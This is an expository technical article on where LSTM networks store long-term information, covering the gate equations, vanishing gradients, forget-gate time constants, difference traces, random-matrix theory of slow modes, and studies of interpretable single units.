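# Where LSTM networks store long-term information: sparse cell units and their responses to past events

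## How an LSTM carries information forward

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a set of numbers from each step to the next. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the design so that an early event could still affect the output hundreds of steps later. By the mid-2010s, products such as Google's speech recognition and translation used LSTMs.

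Language work has since moved to the Transformer, which compares all positions in a text directly instead of passing a state from one step to the next. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, says this happened because LSTMs didn't reduce the loss of old information enough and because their steps have to run one after another, which wastes parallel hardware. LSTMs are still used in forecasting, for example of energy demand and river flow, and newer recurrent designs such as xLSTM, from Hochreiter's team, are meant to make parallel training possible again.

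### Why a plain recurrent network loses the past

A recurrent network applies the same calculation, with the same weights, at every step. In its plain form the calculation is

$$h_t = \sigma(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, and $h_t$ is the hidden state, a list of one number per unit. $W$, $U$ and $b$ are the weights and biases learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a function that squashes any number into a fixed range. The network can retain information about earlier inputs only through $h$, which it recomputes in full at each step.

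Suppose the hidden state at step $t$ changes slightly. By the chain rule, the effect on the hidden state at a later step $t'$ is a product with one factor for each step in between:

$$\frac{\partial h_{t'}}{\partial h_t} = \frac{\partial h_{t'}}{\partial h_{t'-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+2}}{\partial h_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}$$

For a single unit connected to itself, each factor is the unit's weight times the slope of $\sigma$. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, summarising an analysis from Hochreiter's 1991 thesis, point out that the slope of the logistic sigmoid, the usual choice at the time, never exceeds 0.25. Any weight below 4 therefore gives a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.5, about a thousandth of the original effect remains after ten steps, and about $10^{-30}$ after a hundred. Larger weights do not help, because they push the unit to the flat ends of the sigmoid,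 where the slope falls faster than the weight rises. If the factors exceed 1, as they can with other squashing functions, the product grows exponentially and learning becomes unstable. In a network of $n$ units, the effect can travel along many paths, but the total still shrinks exponentially if every weight is smaller than $4/n$.

Training depends on the same product. Backpropagation through time, the standard method, sends the output error backwards through these derivatives to work out how each weight should change. When the product is close to zero, an error at step 200 produces almost no correction to the weights that handled the input at step 1. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. Hanada puts the practical memory of a plain recurrent network at about ten steps.

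A plain recurrent network can in principle retain information for a long time even when the training signal is lost. A unit with a strong connection to itself can settle at one of two stable values and stay there, holding a yes-or-no fact indefinitely, even while the derivatives are close to zero. However, gradient descent has great difficulty finding the weights that would make the network do this.

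In *Long Short-Term Memory*, the technical report that preceded the journal article, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996) trained networks on two sequences that differed only in their first and last symbols. Both symbols were x in one sequence and y in the other, so a network had to remember the first to predict the last. An older training method succeeded in up to 78 per cent of trials when the gap was 4 steps, but never when it was 10 steps, even after five million training sequences. An LSTM with one memory cell succeeded in every trial with a gap of 100 steps, after about 5,000 sequences on average.

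### The constant error carousel and the gates

As an error signal travels back through time, it is multiplied by a factor at each step, so it neither shrinks nor explodes if every factor is exactly 1. For a unit connected to itself, that factor is the connection's weight times the slope of the unit's activation function. The factor can equal 1 whatever the unit's value only if the unit is linear, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber set the weight of the self-connection to 1.0. Such a unit copies its value unchanged from step to step. They named it the constant error carousel because an error signal can circulate backwards through time inside it without changing size.

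A carousel on its own works badly because the same incoming weight has to let the important input in and keep hundreds of irrelevant inputs out, so it receives conflicting updates during training. The outgoing weight has a similar problem, since it must pass on the stored value at the right moment and otherwise keep that value from disturbing the rest of the network. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added an input gate and an output gate, which are multipliers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step.

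The original LSTM had no forget gate. A stored value could change only by addition, so it drifted when the inputs to a cell were mostly of one sign. The original experiments hid part of this problem by resetting every activation to zero between sequences. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, found that the original LSTM failed on continual versions of the standard test problems, and that adding a forget gate made them easy. The forget gate became standard. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the usual design with eight variants, each differing by a single change, across 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. They found that the two most critical components were the forget gate and the squashing function applied to the cell state before output.

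### The equations

Chien, Turek and colleagues (2021), in *Slower is Better*, write the LSTM in the form that most later work uses:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(U_f x_t + W_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(U_i x_t + W_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(U_o x_t + W_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(U_c x_t + W_c h_{t-1} + b_c)\\
c_t &= c_{t-1} \odot f_t + \tilde c_t \odot i_t\\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
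\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, so every position in the layer has its own gates, its own cell state $c$ and its own hidden state $h$. Each position is called a unit, or a "memory cell" in older literature. The logistic sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps the gates between 0 and 1, while $\tanh$ gives values between −1 and 1.

The forget gate $f$ is the fraction of its old cell state that a unit keeps. The candidate value $\tilde c$ is what the unit could write at this step, and the input gate $i$ is the fraction of the candidate that it does write. The new cell state is the sum of what the unit kept and what it wrote. The output gate $o$ then sets how much of the cell state, after squashing, appears in the hidden state, which is the only thing that the output layer and the other units receive. All three gates depend on the current input and on the previous hidden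 states of the whole layer, so what one unit shows can open or close the gates of another. (Some versions, including the one that Greff and colleagues took as their baseline, also connect the cell state directly to the gates.)

An LSTM still multiplies factors together over many steps, but these factors are now the forget gates, because the derivative of $c_t$ with respect to $c_{t-1}$ is $f_t$ if we ignore the indirect route through the hidden states. A gate that stays at 0.97 leaves 0.2 per cent of a stored value after 200 steps, while one that stays at 0.999 leaves 82 per cent. The advantage over the plain network is that training can push the forget gate very close to 1, and can do so in some units and not in others.

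### One unit over three steps

Take a single unit whose cell state starts at zero. The gate values below are invented, but a trained network could produce them.

| Step | $f$ | $i$ | $\tilde c$ | $o$ | $c$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 2. Keep | 0.99 | 0.02 | −0.50 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| 3. Show | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

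At step 1 the input gate is open, and the unit writes 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. At step 2 the candidate is −0.50, which would greatly reduce the stored value if added in full, but the input gate admits only 2 per cent of it, so the cell state becomes 0.99 × 0.76 + 0.02 × (−0.50) = 0.74. At step 3 the cell state barely changes, but the output gate opens and the hidden state rises from 0.03 to 0.95 × tanh(0.74) = 0.60.

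A researcher who recorded only $h$ would see almost no activity at steps 1 and 2 and a burst at step 3. They might conclude that the unit responds to the input at step 3, even though $c$ had held the information throughout.

### What c stores, what h shows, what the weights learned

The cell state holds what the network has retained so far from the current pass through a single sequence. The hidden state is the part of the cell state exposed at a given moment, and a unit can store a great deal while exposing almost none of it. Because hidden states feed back into every unit's gates and candidate values, a second unit can write information exposed by the first into its own cell state and keep it after the first has lost it.

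An LSTM's weights change during training and then stay fixed, so they are identical for every sequence the network reads. The weights may encode the rule that a plural subject takes a plural verb, but only the state can carry the fact that the subject of the current sentence is plural. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used "long-term memory" for slowly changing weights and "short-term memory" for activations, and they named the architecture "long short-term memory" because its short-term memory lasts a long time. So "long-term information" in an LSTM means information in the state that survives many steps within one sequence.

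### Two tasks that need memory

Researchers who study this memory return again and again to two tasks.

In Chien and colleagues' version of the artificial copy task, the network reads ten symbols drawn at random from a set of eight, then $T$ copies of a meaningless filler symbol, then a signal to output the ten symbols in their original order. They tested networks of 128 units with delays of 200, 500 and 1,000 steps, and scored the share of the ten symbols recalled correctly. The filler gives no information about the symbols, so any accuracy above chance (one in eight) must come from the state. There are $8^{10}$ possible lists, so storing one takes 30 bits. That would require at least 30 of the 128 units if each held one yes-or-no value, but a cell state is a real number and can hold more. In one of the 1997 experiments, networks with four memory cells added two arbitrary decimal numbers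 after a gap of at least 500 steps, with about one error in 2,560 test sequences.

English verbs agree in number with their subjects ("they walk" but "she walks"), so a network that predicts the verb needs the number of the subject. In "the letters from the lawyer are late", the subject is plural, but the noun nearest the verb is singular. Linguists call such a noun an attractor. Linzen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained LSTMs to read a sentence up to the verb and predict whether the verb is singular or plural. The overall error rate was 0.83 per cent, but most sentences are easy, so sentences with attractors are a better test of whether the network tracks the subject's number.

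Reports of the networks' accuracy on sentences with attractors seem to conflict. Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, report 82 per cent accuracy with as many as four attractors, whereas *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes accuracy worse than chance at four. The figures probably belong to different networks. The 2016 study also tested an LSTM trained only to predict the next word, which made eight times as many errors overall as the network trained on agreement and did much worse with attractors. The study was pessimistic about next-word training, but Linzen and Baroni describe 2018 work by Gulordava and colleagues, whose LSTMs learned from next-word prediction alone and still reached high agreement accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian.

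The copying task requires an LSTM to hold 30 bits across hundreds of empty steps, while agreement requires it to hold only one bit, usually across a handful of words. But each of those words could cause the network to overwrite the bit.

### A few units or many

The LSTM equations do not determine which units hold the information during the gap. Because the gates act on each unit separately, a network can keep one unit's value almost unchanged while it overwrites its neighbours. Information stored in one unit or a few has a sparse code, while information spread over many units has a distributed code. Either code can produce the same output, because the output layer takes a weighted sum of all the units' hidden states. If the weights are equal, one unit that changes by 1.0 has the same effect on the sum as a hundred units that each change by 0.01. An observer who watches only one of those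 hundred units will probably miss the information.

The task sets the minimum number of memory cells a network needs, but not how many it uses. For a problem with a gap of 1,000 steps and one binary fact to remember, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave the network two memory cells and remarked that one would have been enough. For richer inputs they grouped cells into blocks with shared gates, because "it is not so easy to code a distributed input within a single cell". In one of their tasks, a small network had to report the order of two widely separated symbols, each an X or a Y. It could have kept each symbol in its own block, but typical solutions used a single block, which stored the first symbol and then changed its value according to the second.

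Real layers have hundreds of units, which leaves room for mixed arrangements. A few units may carry most of a fact while many others carry traces of it, or the fact may pass from unit to unit so that none holds it for the whole interval. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber noticed during training that two cells could end up storing the same thing. A recording of either cell would then show a clear memory, but switching off just one might not hurt the network's performance.

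## Impulse, no response and sustained step: what the equations predict

A unit's cell state mixes everything the unit has stored from the sequence, so a raw recording rarely shows which past event a given value comes from. A researcher can isolate the effect of one event by running the same trained network on two sequences that differ only in that event, then subtracting the unit's value in the second run from its value in the first at each step. The resulting difference trace is exactly zero before the event, and any nonzero value after that is an effect of the event.

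### The difference trace of one unit

Call the two runs A and B, and number the steps so that the event falls at step 0. Both runs reach it with the same cell state, $c_{-1}$. Immediately afterwards the cell states differ by

$$d = (f_0^A - f_0^B)\,c_{-1} + (i_0^A \tilde c_0^A - i_0^B \tilde c_0^B)$$

The input-gate terms give the difference in what the unit writes. The forget-gate terms are included because an event can also change the cell state by making the unit discard some of what it holds. If a unit holds 0.8, and its forget gate falls to 0.10 in run A but stays at 0.99 in run B, the cell states differ by 0.71 even if the unit writes nothing in either run.

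Now suppose that from step 1 onwards the gates and the candidate value are the same in both runs. The unit then writes the same amount in each, and the subtraction removes it:

$$c_t^A - c_t^B = f_t\,(c_{t-1}^A - c_{t-1}^B)$$

After $n$ steps the difference is

$$\Delta c_n = d \times f_1 f_2 \cdots f_n$$

This holds even if the inputs continue and the unit stores new information, because that shifts both recordings by the same amount and doesn't change their difference.

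Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, reach the same product by expanding the cell-state equation back to the start of the sequence:

$$c_t = \sum_{j=0}^{t} \Big( i_j \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k \Big)\, \tilde c_j$$

The weight of each past candidate value in the current cell state is the input gate at the step when the value was written, multiplied by every forget gate since. No factor exceeds 1, so the weight can only shrink with time. Levy and colleagues describe this as a built-in bias towards nearby words.

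### The three shapes

In one run, the unit writes 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 at the event, as in the earlier worked example, and in the other run it writes nothing at that step. The table shows the difference in $c$ between the two runs over time for three settings of the gates.

| Shape | $i$ at the event | $f$ afterwards | At once | 1 step later | 5 steps | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
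| Impulse response | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.0000007 | 0 |
| No response | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Sustained step response | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

A low forget gate gives an impulse response, in which the trace jumps and then fades within a few steps. A unit gives no response if its input gate is closed or its candidate value is near zero in both runs, provided that its forget gate also behaves the same way in both or the unit had nothing stored. In the table, the unit with no response has the same forget gate value as the unit with the sustained step. It could be storing some other fact, so a forget gate near 1 shows that a unit can keep information for a long time, but not that it is keeping information about the event being tested.

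A sustained step requires a forget gate near 1 at every time step of the interval. One low value is enough to end it. For example, 199 time steps at 0.999 and one at 0.1 leave 8 per cent of the original difference. A network can use this to clear a unit once the information is no longer needed.

The same unit could count as a sustained step in one study and a slow fade in another, because the classification depends on the length of the gap as well as the gate value. With $f$ at 0.97, a unit retains 86 per cent of a difference after five steps, which is plenty for a verb five words after its subject. After the 200 empty steps of the copy task, it retains almost nothing.

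### What engineers mean by impulse and step

To engineers, an impulse is an input that is on for a single moment, and a step is an input that switches on and stays on. The system's response to each is called its "impulse response" or "step response", whatever shape that response takes. *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018) follows this usage when it reports the step responses of isolated LSTM units.

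The simplest memory is a unit with state $c_t = f c_{t-1} + x_t$, where $f$ is fixed and the input $x_t$ is added directly. The unit is leaky if $f$ is well below 1. If $f$ is almost 1, it is a near-perfect integrator, meaning that it adds up its inputs and loses very little.

| | Input of 1 once, then 0 (engineer's impulse) | Input of 1 at every step (engineer's step) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky unit, $f = 0.9$ | Jumps to 1, falls to 0.35 after ten more steps, then vanishes | Climbs and levels off at 10 |
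| Near-perfect integrator, $f = 0.999$ | Jumps to 1, still at 0.82 after 200 more steps | Reaches 181 after 200 steps, still climbing towards 1,000 |

In engineering terms, an integrator therefore responds to an impulse with a step-shaped curve and to a step with a ramp. The ramp is the drift that Gers and colleagues added the forget gate to stop. If an event occurs in one sequence but not in its copy, the difference between the two inputs is an impulse in this sense. When applied to difference traces, "impulse response" and "sustained step response" both describe reactions to that one brief event.

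### Time constants and gate biases

If the forget gate has the same value at every step, the product becomes a power, $f^n$, and the difference decays exponentially. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, describe the rate by a time constant:

$$f^n = e^{-n/T}, \qquad T = -\frac{1}{\ln f} = \frac{1}{\ln(1 + e^{-b_f})}$$

After $T$ steps a unit retains $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, of the difference. The last expression holds when the forget gate depends only on its bias, so that $f = \sigma(b_f)$. Solving that expression for $b_f$ gives the bias needed for a desired time constant, $b_f = -\ln(e^{1/T} - 1)$.

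| Forget gate $f$ | Share left after 200 steps | Time constant $T$ (steps) | Bias $b_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 in 10 billion | 9.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.97 | 0.2% | 33 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 13% | 99.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 82% | 999.5 | 6.9 |

At 0.9 the information is permanently lost to rounding. Most neural networks use 32-bit arithmetic, in which neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 6 in 100 million apart, too far apart to register a difference of 7 in 10 billion. At 0.97 the remainder survives rounding, and another unit could in principle amplify it, but the weight would have to be more than 400 times larger than for a fresh signal and would amplify everything else in the cell too.

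The last column shows how training can reach such extreme gates. Raising the forget gate from 0.9 to 0.999 multiplies the time constant by about a hundred, but the bias only has to rise from 2.2 to 6.9 because the time constant grows roughly as $e^{b_f}$. The initial bias still matters. Common advice is to start it at 1 or 2, which gives time constants of about 3 and 8 steps. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, argue that this works for medium-range dependencies but fails for very long ones, and they propose choosing the initial biases to match the expected gap.

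Tallec and Ollivier arrived at the time-constant reading of gates by asking what a network needs if the same data comes in more slowly, for instance with blanks between the symbols. Slowing the data by a constant factor turns a plain recurrent unit into a leaky one, which at each step keeps a share $1-\alpha$ of its old value and replaces the rest. Such a unit retains information for a time proportional to $1/\alpha$. If the speed of the data varies, $\alpha$ has to vary too, so the network must recompute it from its inputs, which makes it a gate. They conclude that for a unit to remember over about $T$ steps, its forget gate should be near $1 - 1/T$ and its input gate near $1/T$. For forget gates close to 1, this rule agrees closely with the exact logarithmic formula. A gate of 0.99 gives 100 steps by the rule and 99.5 by the formula.

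### When later inputs arrive

The derivation by Mahto and colleagues relies on two simplifying conditions, which no working LSTM meets. First, the network receives no further input after the event, so $x_t = 0$. Second, the weights from $h$ to the forget gate and to the candidate value are set to zero, along with the candidate's bias. Nothing new is then added to the unit's cell state, and its forget gate stays at $\sigma(b_f)$, so the cell state shrinks by the same factor at each step.

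The analysis still mostly holds if we drop the first simplification and let inputs continue. Ohno and Kumagai (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning Long-term Temporal Dependencies*, suggest measuring memory by how much a small change in an earlier state alters a later one, instead of by the size of the state itself. Without feedback, this sensitivity is exactly the product of the forget gates. New inputs keep the cell state from decaying to zero, but the trace of the old event still decays. This decay may not be a smooth exponential, because the forget gates now change with the inputs.

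Varying gates also complicate the estimate of a unit's time constant. Mahto and colleagues average the forget gate over test sequences and put the mean into the formula for $T$, but the surviving difference depends on the product of the gate values, not their sum. For example, a gate that stays at 0.999 for 99 steps and drops to 0.01 for one has a mean of 0.989, which gives a time constant of 91 steps. Yet less than 1 per cent of the difference survives those 100 steps, which is equivalent to a constant gate with a time constant of 21 steps. The mean never understates retention, and it overstates it most for units that hold a value almost unchanged and then clear it, as one would expect a good memory unit to do.

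### When the hidden state feeds back

Feedback changes more. Once the event has altered any unit's hidden state, it can alter every unit's gates and candidate value at the next step, and the writes no longer cancel. The exact equation for the difference trace is then

$$\Delta c_t = f_t^A\,\Delta c_{t-1} + (f_t^A - f_t^B)\,c_{t-1}^B + (i_t^A \tilde c_t^A - i_t^B \tilde c_t^B)$$

Only the term with $\Delta c_{t-1}$ is retention in the sense of the simple theory. The other terms describe a unit that discards or writes different amounts in the two runs because of its own output or other units' outputs at the previous step.

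These extra terms can produce a sustained step in a unit whose forget gate is low. Consider one unit with $f = 0.5$, $i = 0.5$ and an open output gate, whose hidden state feeds its own candidate value with a weight of 2. At each step it loses half of its cell state, then adds a new amount with the same sign. The loss and the addition balance at $c = 0.89$ and $c = -0.89$, and both values are stable. If an event determines which value the unit settles at, the cell state differs by 1.78 between the two outcomes for as long as nothing disturbs the unit, although the time constant for $f = 0.5$ is only 1.4 steps. A plain recurrent unit can have the same two-valued memory. Two or more units can also form such a loop together, in which case none of them could store the information alone.

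Feedback can also work the other way, closing the forget gate of a unit that would otherwise have kept the difference.

Ohno and Kumagai looked for signs of feedback in LSTMs before and after training. The networks classified handwritten digits read one pixel at a time, over 784 steps, and sensor recordings of human movement, over 128 steps. They measured how strongly a small change in each input would affect the final loss. In untrained networks this sensitivity fell exponentially with distance from the end of the sequence, as the simple theory predicts, but after training it no longer did. They attribute the change to the recurrent weights, which had become too large to ignore.

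That explanation is plausible, but it is not the only one. Their measure sums sensitivity across the whole network, and a sum of exponentials with different time constants is not itself an exponential. Mahto and colleagues use such sums to approximate slower, power-law forgetting. Forget gates are similar across an untrained network but may vary widely in a trained one, so the curve could change shape without any contribution from feedback. Distinguishing the two explanations would require traces of individual units.

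### Slow modes in networks with random weights

A separate line of theory keeps the feedback but uses random weights instead of trained ones. Physicists have methods that predict the average behaviour of such networks exactly in the limit of very large networks. The theory centres on the Jacobian, a table that lists how a small change in each number of the state at one step alters each number at the next. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which certain patterns of change, called modes, grow or shrink per step. A mode with an eigenvalue near 1 is slow, so a difference along it lasts.

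Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, showed that as the recurrent weights into an LSTM's forget gates grow, the gates become either almost open or almost shut, and eigenvalues gather near 1. In the limit where every gate is fully open or fully shut, and with a simplified squashing function, a layer of $N$ units has $N/2$ modes with an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Stronger weights into the input and output gates instead mostly enlarge the largest eigenvalue, which determines whether small differences die out or explode.

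An eigenvalue describes a single step, and a unit whose forget gate is open now may close it at the next, so slow modes at one moment don't guarantee a long memory. In *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2020) studied a related model that runs in continuous time and has one state per unit. They found that the slow modes also appear in growth rates measured over long runs. When the gates were close to perfect switches and the recurrent weights were not too strong, the network became marginally stable, meaning that a difference neither grew nor shrank noticeably. The network then worked as an integrator. A gate could also reset the memory depending on the context.

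An integrator built from plain recurrent weights works only if those weights are balanced precisely. A factor of 0.97 instead of 1 erases most of the stored value within a hundred steps. With a sigmoid forget gate, a wide range of weights produces a nearly perfect integrator, because the sigmoid is close to 1 for any large positive argument. It is 0.9991 at 7 and 0.99995 at 10.

Fioratti, Marcaccioli and Casola (2026), in *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, recently reduced the competition between retention and feedback to one formula. Near the all-zero state and without input, the Jacobian of a random LSTM splits into the forget gates, which act on each unit separately, and a random matrix scaled by a gain $g$, which mixes the units. When every unit has the same gate values, the zero state loses its stability at

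$$g_c = \frac{1 - f}{i \, o}$$

With all biases at zero, every gate equals 0.5 and the critical gain is $g_c = 2$, which matches the simulations. Below this gain, all differences eventually die out. Above it, the network is chaotic, and a small difference in one unit grows and spreads to the rest.

Raising $f$ to 0.99 while $i$ and $o$ stay at 0.5 lowers the critical gain to 0.04, because units that forget very slowly give even weak feedback time to accumulate. Lowering $i$ to 0.01 brings the critical gain back to 2, so a stable long memory needs input gates that are mostly closed as well as forget gates that are mostly open. Chaos can cause false positives in difference traces, because in a chaotic network an early event leaves large differences in many units at step 200 even if none of them stores the event in a form that the output can use. Such traces should look irregular instead of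 flat, and their sign should vary from one pair of sequences to the next.

*Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) cites analyses by Can and by Ohno and Kumagai as evidence that the forget gate is the main influence on an LSTM's timescale. This is well supported for networks before training, but Ohno and Kumagai's curves don't show whether it holds for trained networks.

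### Why the cell state and the hidden state can disagree

A researcher can compute a difference trace for $h$ as well as for $c$, and the two may look nothing alike. From $h = o \tanh(c)$ it follows that

$$\Delta h = o^A\,(\tanh c^A - \tanh c^B) + (o^A - o^B)\tanh c^B$$

As in the earlier worked example, a closed output gate can hide a stored value. If the gate stays at 0.02 in both runs, $h$ differs between them by at most 0.04, however large the difference in $c$. A unit with a sustained step in $c$ then has practically no response in $h$.

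The squashing function can hide a difference between cell states even when the output gate is fully open, because the cell state is a running total with no upper limit and $\tanh$ flattens large values. Suppose a unit counts something and has reached 3 in one run and 4 in the other. The hidden states are 0.995 and 0.999, a difference of 0.004, whereas cell states of 0 and 1 would give a difference of 0.76. The cell state still holds the count, and partly forgetting it can make the difference easier to read from the hidden state. If the forget gate later drops to 0.2 for one step, the cell states become 0.6 and 0.8, and the hidden states differ by 0.13.

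The hidden states can also differ when the cell states are the same. Suppose a unit's cell state is 0.74 in both runs, but its output gate is 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other because another unit stores the event. The hidden states then differ by 0.50, although this unit has stored nothing about the event. Someone who looks only at a trace of $h$ can therefore miss a unit that stores the information, or mistake a unit that only reacts to it for one that stores it.

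### Why the axes of the cell state matter

A layer of 128 units has a cell state of 128 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Nothing so far rules out storing a fact along a diagonal, as a particular combination of many units, rather than along a single axis. If every direction were equally good for storage, looking at units one at a time would be an arbitrary choice.

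Directions in the cell state are not equivalent, because the forget gates multiply each unit's value by that unit's own number, without mixing units. In the Jacobian that Can and colleagues derive, the block from $c$ to $c$ is diagonal, with the forget gates as its entries. In rotated axes, each a blend of several units, the forgetting step would mix the coordinates unless all the forget gates were equal.

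Suppose an event changes two units by 1 each, and their forget gates are 0.99 and 0.5. The change starts on the diagonal between the two units' axes. Ten steps later it is 0.90 in the first unit and 0.001 in the second, so it lies almost exactly along the first unit's axis. Over a long gap, the forget gates turn any stored change towards the axes of the units that forget least.

This argument gives a reason to inspect single units, but it doesn't show that the code is sparse. If fifty units all keep their forget gates at 0.999, information stored along any direction in their fifty-dimensional space decays equally slowly, so the network can store a fact across all fifty. In the 1997 design, the cells in each memory block shared their gates, so a fact could be spread across a block's cells in the same way. The argument also covers only what the forget gates retain. The constraint is weaker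 for facts that survive through feedback, because they pass through $h$ at every step.

The gates, the candidate values and the output layer all read $h$ through full weight matrices, so each receives a weighted sum over all the units. A gate with a weight of 3 on one unit and −3 on another responds to the difference between their hidden states. Each unit may also vary for unrelated reasons. $h$ can therefore represent a fact along any direction, and a search that checks the hidden state one unit at a time may miss the fact even when the rest of the network uses it.

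### How much the additive memory does

The theory is simplest without feedback, so it matters how much LSTMs need it. Levy and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the architecture and training the reduced networks from scratch. They compared the full LSTM with four reduced versions on four language tasks, using settings that other researchers had tuned for the full LSTM. In the first reduced version, the candidate value was a linear function of the current input and did not depend on $h$. The second also removed the output gate. In the third, both the candidate and the gates depended only on the current input, so the additive update of $c$ was the only recurrence left. The fourth kept the plain recurrent network inside the LSTM and removed the gates and the memory cell.

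| Version in Levy and colleagues | Perplexity, next-word prediction (lower is better) | Parsing accuracy, labelled (%) | Translation score, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 83.9 | 88.05 | 38.19 |
| Candidate from input only | 80.5 | 88.49 | 37.84 |
| Candidate from input only, no output gate | 81.6 | 88.31 | 38.36 |
| Candidate and gates from input only | 83.3 | 87.96 | 36.98 |
| No gates or memory cell | 140.9 | 84.61 | 26.52 |

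Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Removing the memory cell made these scores much worse, while removing the recurrence from the candidate value barely changed them. Results on question answering were similar. Levy and colleagues conclude that the additive connection in the memory cell is the most important computational element of an LSTM, and that the plain recurrent network around it contributes little.

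The version whose candidate and gates depend only on the input satisfies the assumption behind the product formula. Both runs receive the same inputs after the event, so they have the same gates, and the difference trace is exactly $d$ times the product of the forget gates. (In a stack of layers, this holds for the bottom layer, since the layers above receive the changed hidden states as input.) This version comes close to a full LSTM in performance, which suggests that language tasks can mostly do without memory held in feedback loops. It scored 1.2 BLEU points lower in translation, and in a larger next-word model its perplexity was 82.9, against 78.8 for the full LSTM.

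These scores provide little evidence about gaps of hundreds of steps, because they average over ordinary text, where most predictions depend on nearby words. Each reduced network was also trained from scratch, so the experiment shows what a network can do without feedback. A full LSTM has feedback connections during training and may learn to store part of its information in them, even where a simpler solution would have worked.

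## Watching single units while the network reads

A researcher can look for stored facts without changing the network or its input. They run a trained network over ordinary text, record each unit's cell state at every step, and search for a unit whose value follows some feature of the text. There is no second run to subtract to remove other influences, so the method works best when one feature dominates the unit's value.

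### Units that follow quotes, lines and indentation

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, watched single units in LSTMs trained on real text, which they believed nobody had done before. Their networks were character-level language models, which read one character at a time and assign a probability to every possible next character. They trained some on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters, nearly all plain English) and others on the C source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million characters, full of brackets and indentation). The best LSTM for the novel had three layers, and the best for the code had two. Both had about 1.3 million weights and biases.

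Karpathy and his co-authors printed passages and coloured each character according to one unit's value of $\tanh(c)$, from red at −1 to blue at +1. This measure leaves out the output gate, so it shows a stored value even when the unit isn't outputting it. Some of the patterns were easy to interpret. One unit started high on each new line and fell slowly with every character until the next line break. Others activated inside quotation marks, comments, or the parentheses of an "if" statement, and one grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented.

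In the published example, the quote unit stayed on for about 230 characters. Training had split the text into stretches of 100 characters, so a wrong prediction at the end of such a quote could not be used to correct how the network handled the opening quotation mark. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that these units first developed on shorter patterns and then generalised. The LSTM equations make this plausible, because a forget gate has no built-in time limit. A gate that stays at 0.999 until the closing quotation mark works for a quote of 50 characters and still keeps 79 per cent of the stored value after 230.

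The networks' predictions also suggest long memory. The LSTM predicted closing braces in the kernel code only slightly better than a model limited to the previous 20 characters when the matching opening brace was within that range. Its advantage grew with distance up to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. The LSTM's state must have carried information about the opening brace, but we can't tell from prediction scores which units carried it.

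Most units showed no pattern that a person could name. A rough estimate at the time was that about 5 per cent did.

### Gate saturation

Karpathy and colleagues also recorded the gates. They called a gate right-saturated when its value was above 0.9 and left-saturated when it was below 0.1. For each gate they calculated the share of test characters on which it was in each condition, then plotted it as a dot, with the right-saturated share on the horizontal axis and the left-saturated share on the vertical. The two shares can't add up to more than 1, so every dot lies on or below a diagonal line. For forget gates, the position of the dot has a direct meaning:

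| Position of the dot | Forget gate | Effect on the unit | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom right | Nearly always above 0.9 | Keeps most of its cell state at each step | Several units |
| Top left | Nearly always below 0.1 | Discards its past at each step | No units |
| Near the diagonal, between the corners | Switches between the extremes | Keeps, then clears | Common above the first layer |
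| Near the origin | Mostly between 0.1 and 0.9 | Forgets gradually | Typical of the first layer |

"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" describes the units at the bottom right of the plot as nearly perfect integrators. That may be too generous, because the saturation threshold of 0.9 is low. A gate fixed at 0.91 and one fixed at 0.999 would appear at the same point, yet the first loses almost everything within 100 characters. To keep half of a stored value for 230 characters, a constant forget gate must be at least 0.997. A dot at the bottom right therefore shows only that a unit might have a long memory. The plots also don't label individual units, so we can't tell from them whether the quote unit was among the integrators.

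No unit had an output gate that was always open or always closed. This is consistent with units storing values and outputting them only at certain times, but it doesn't show what information they store.

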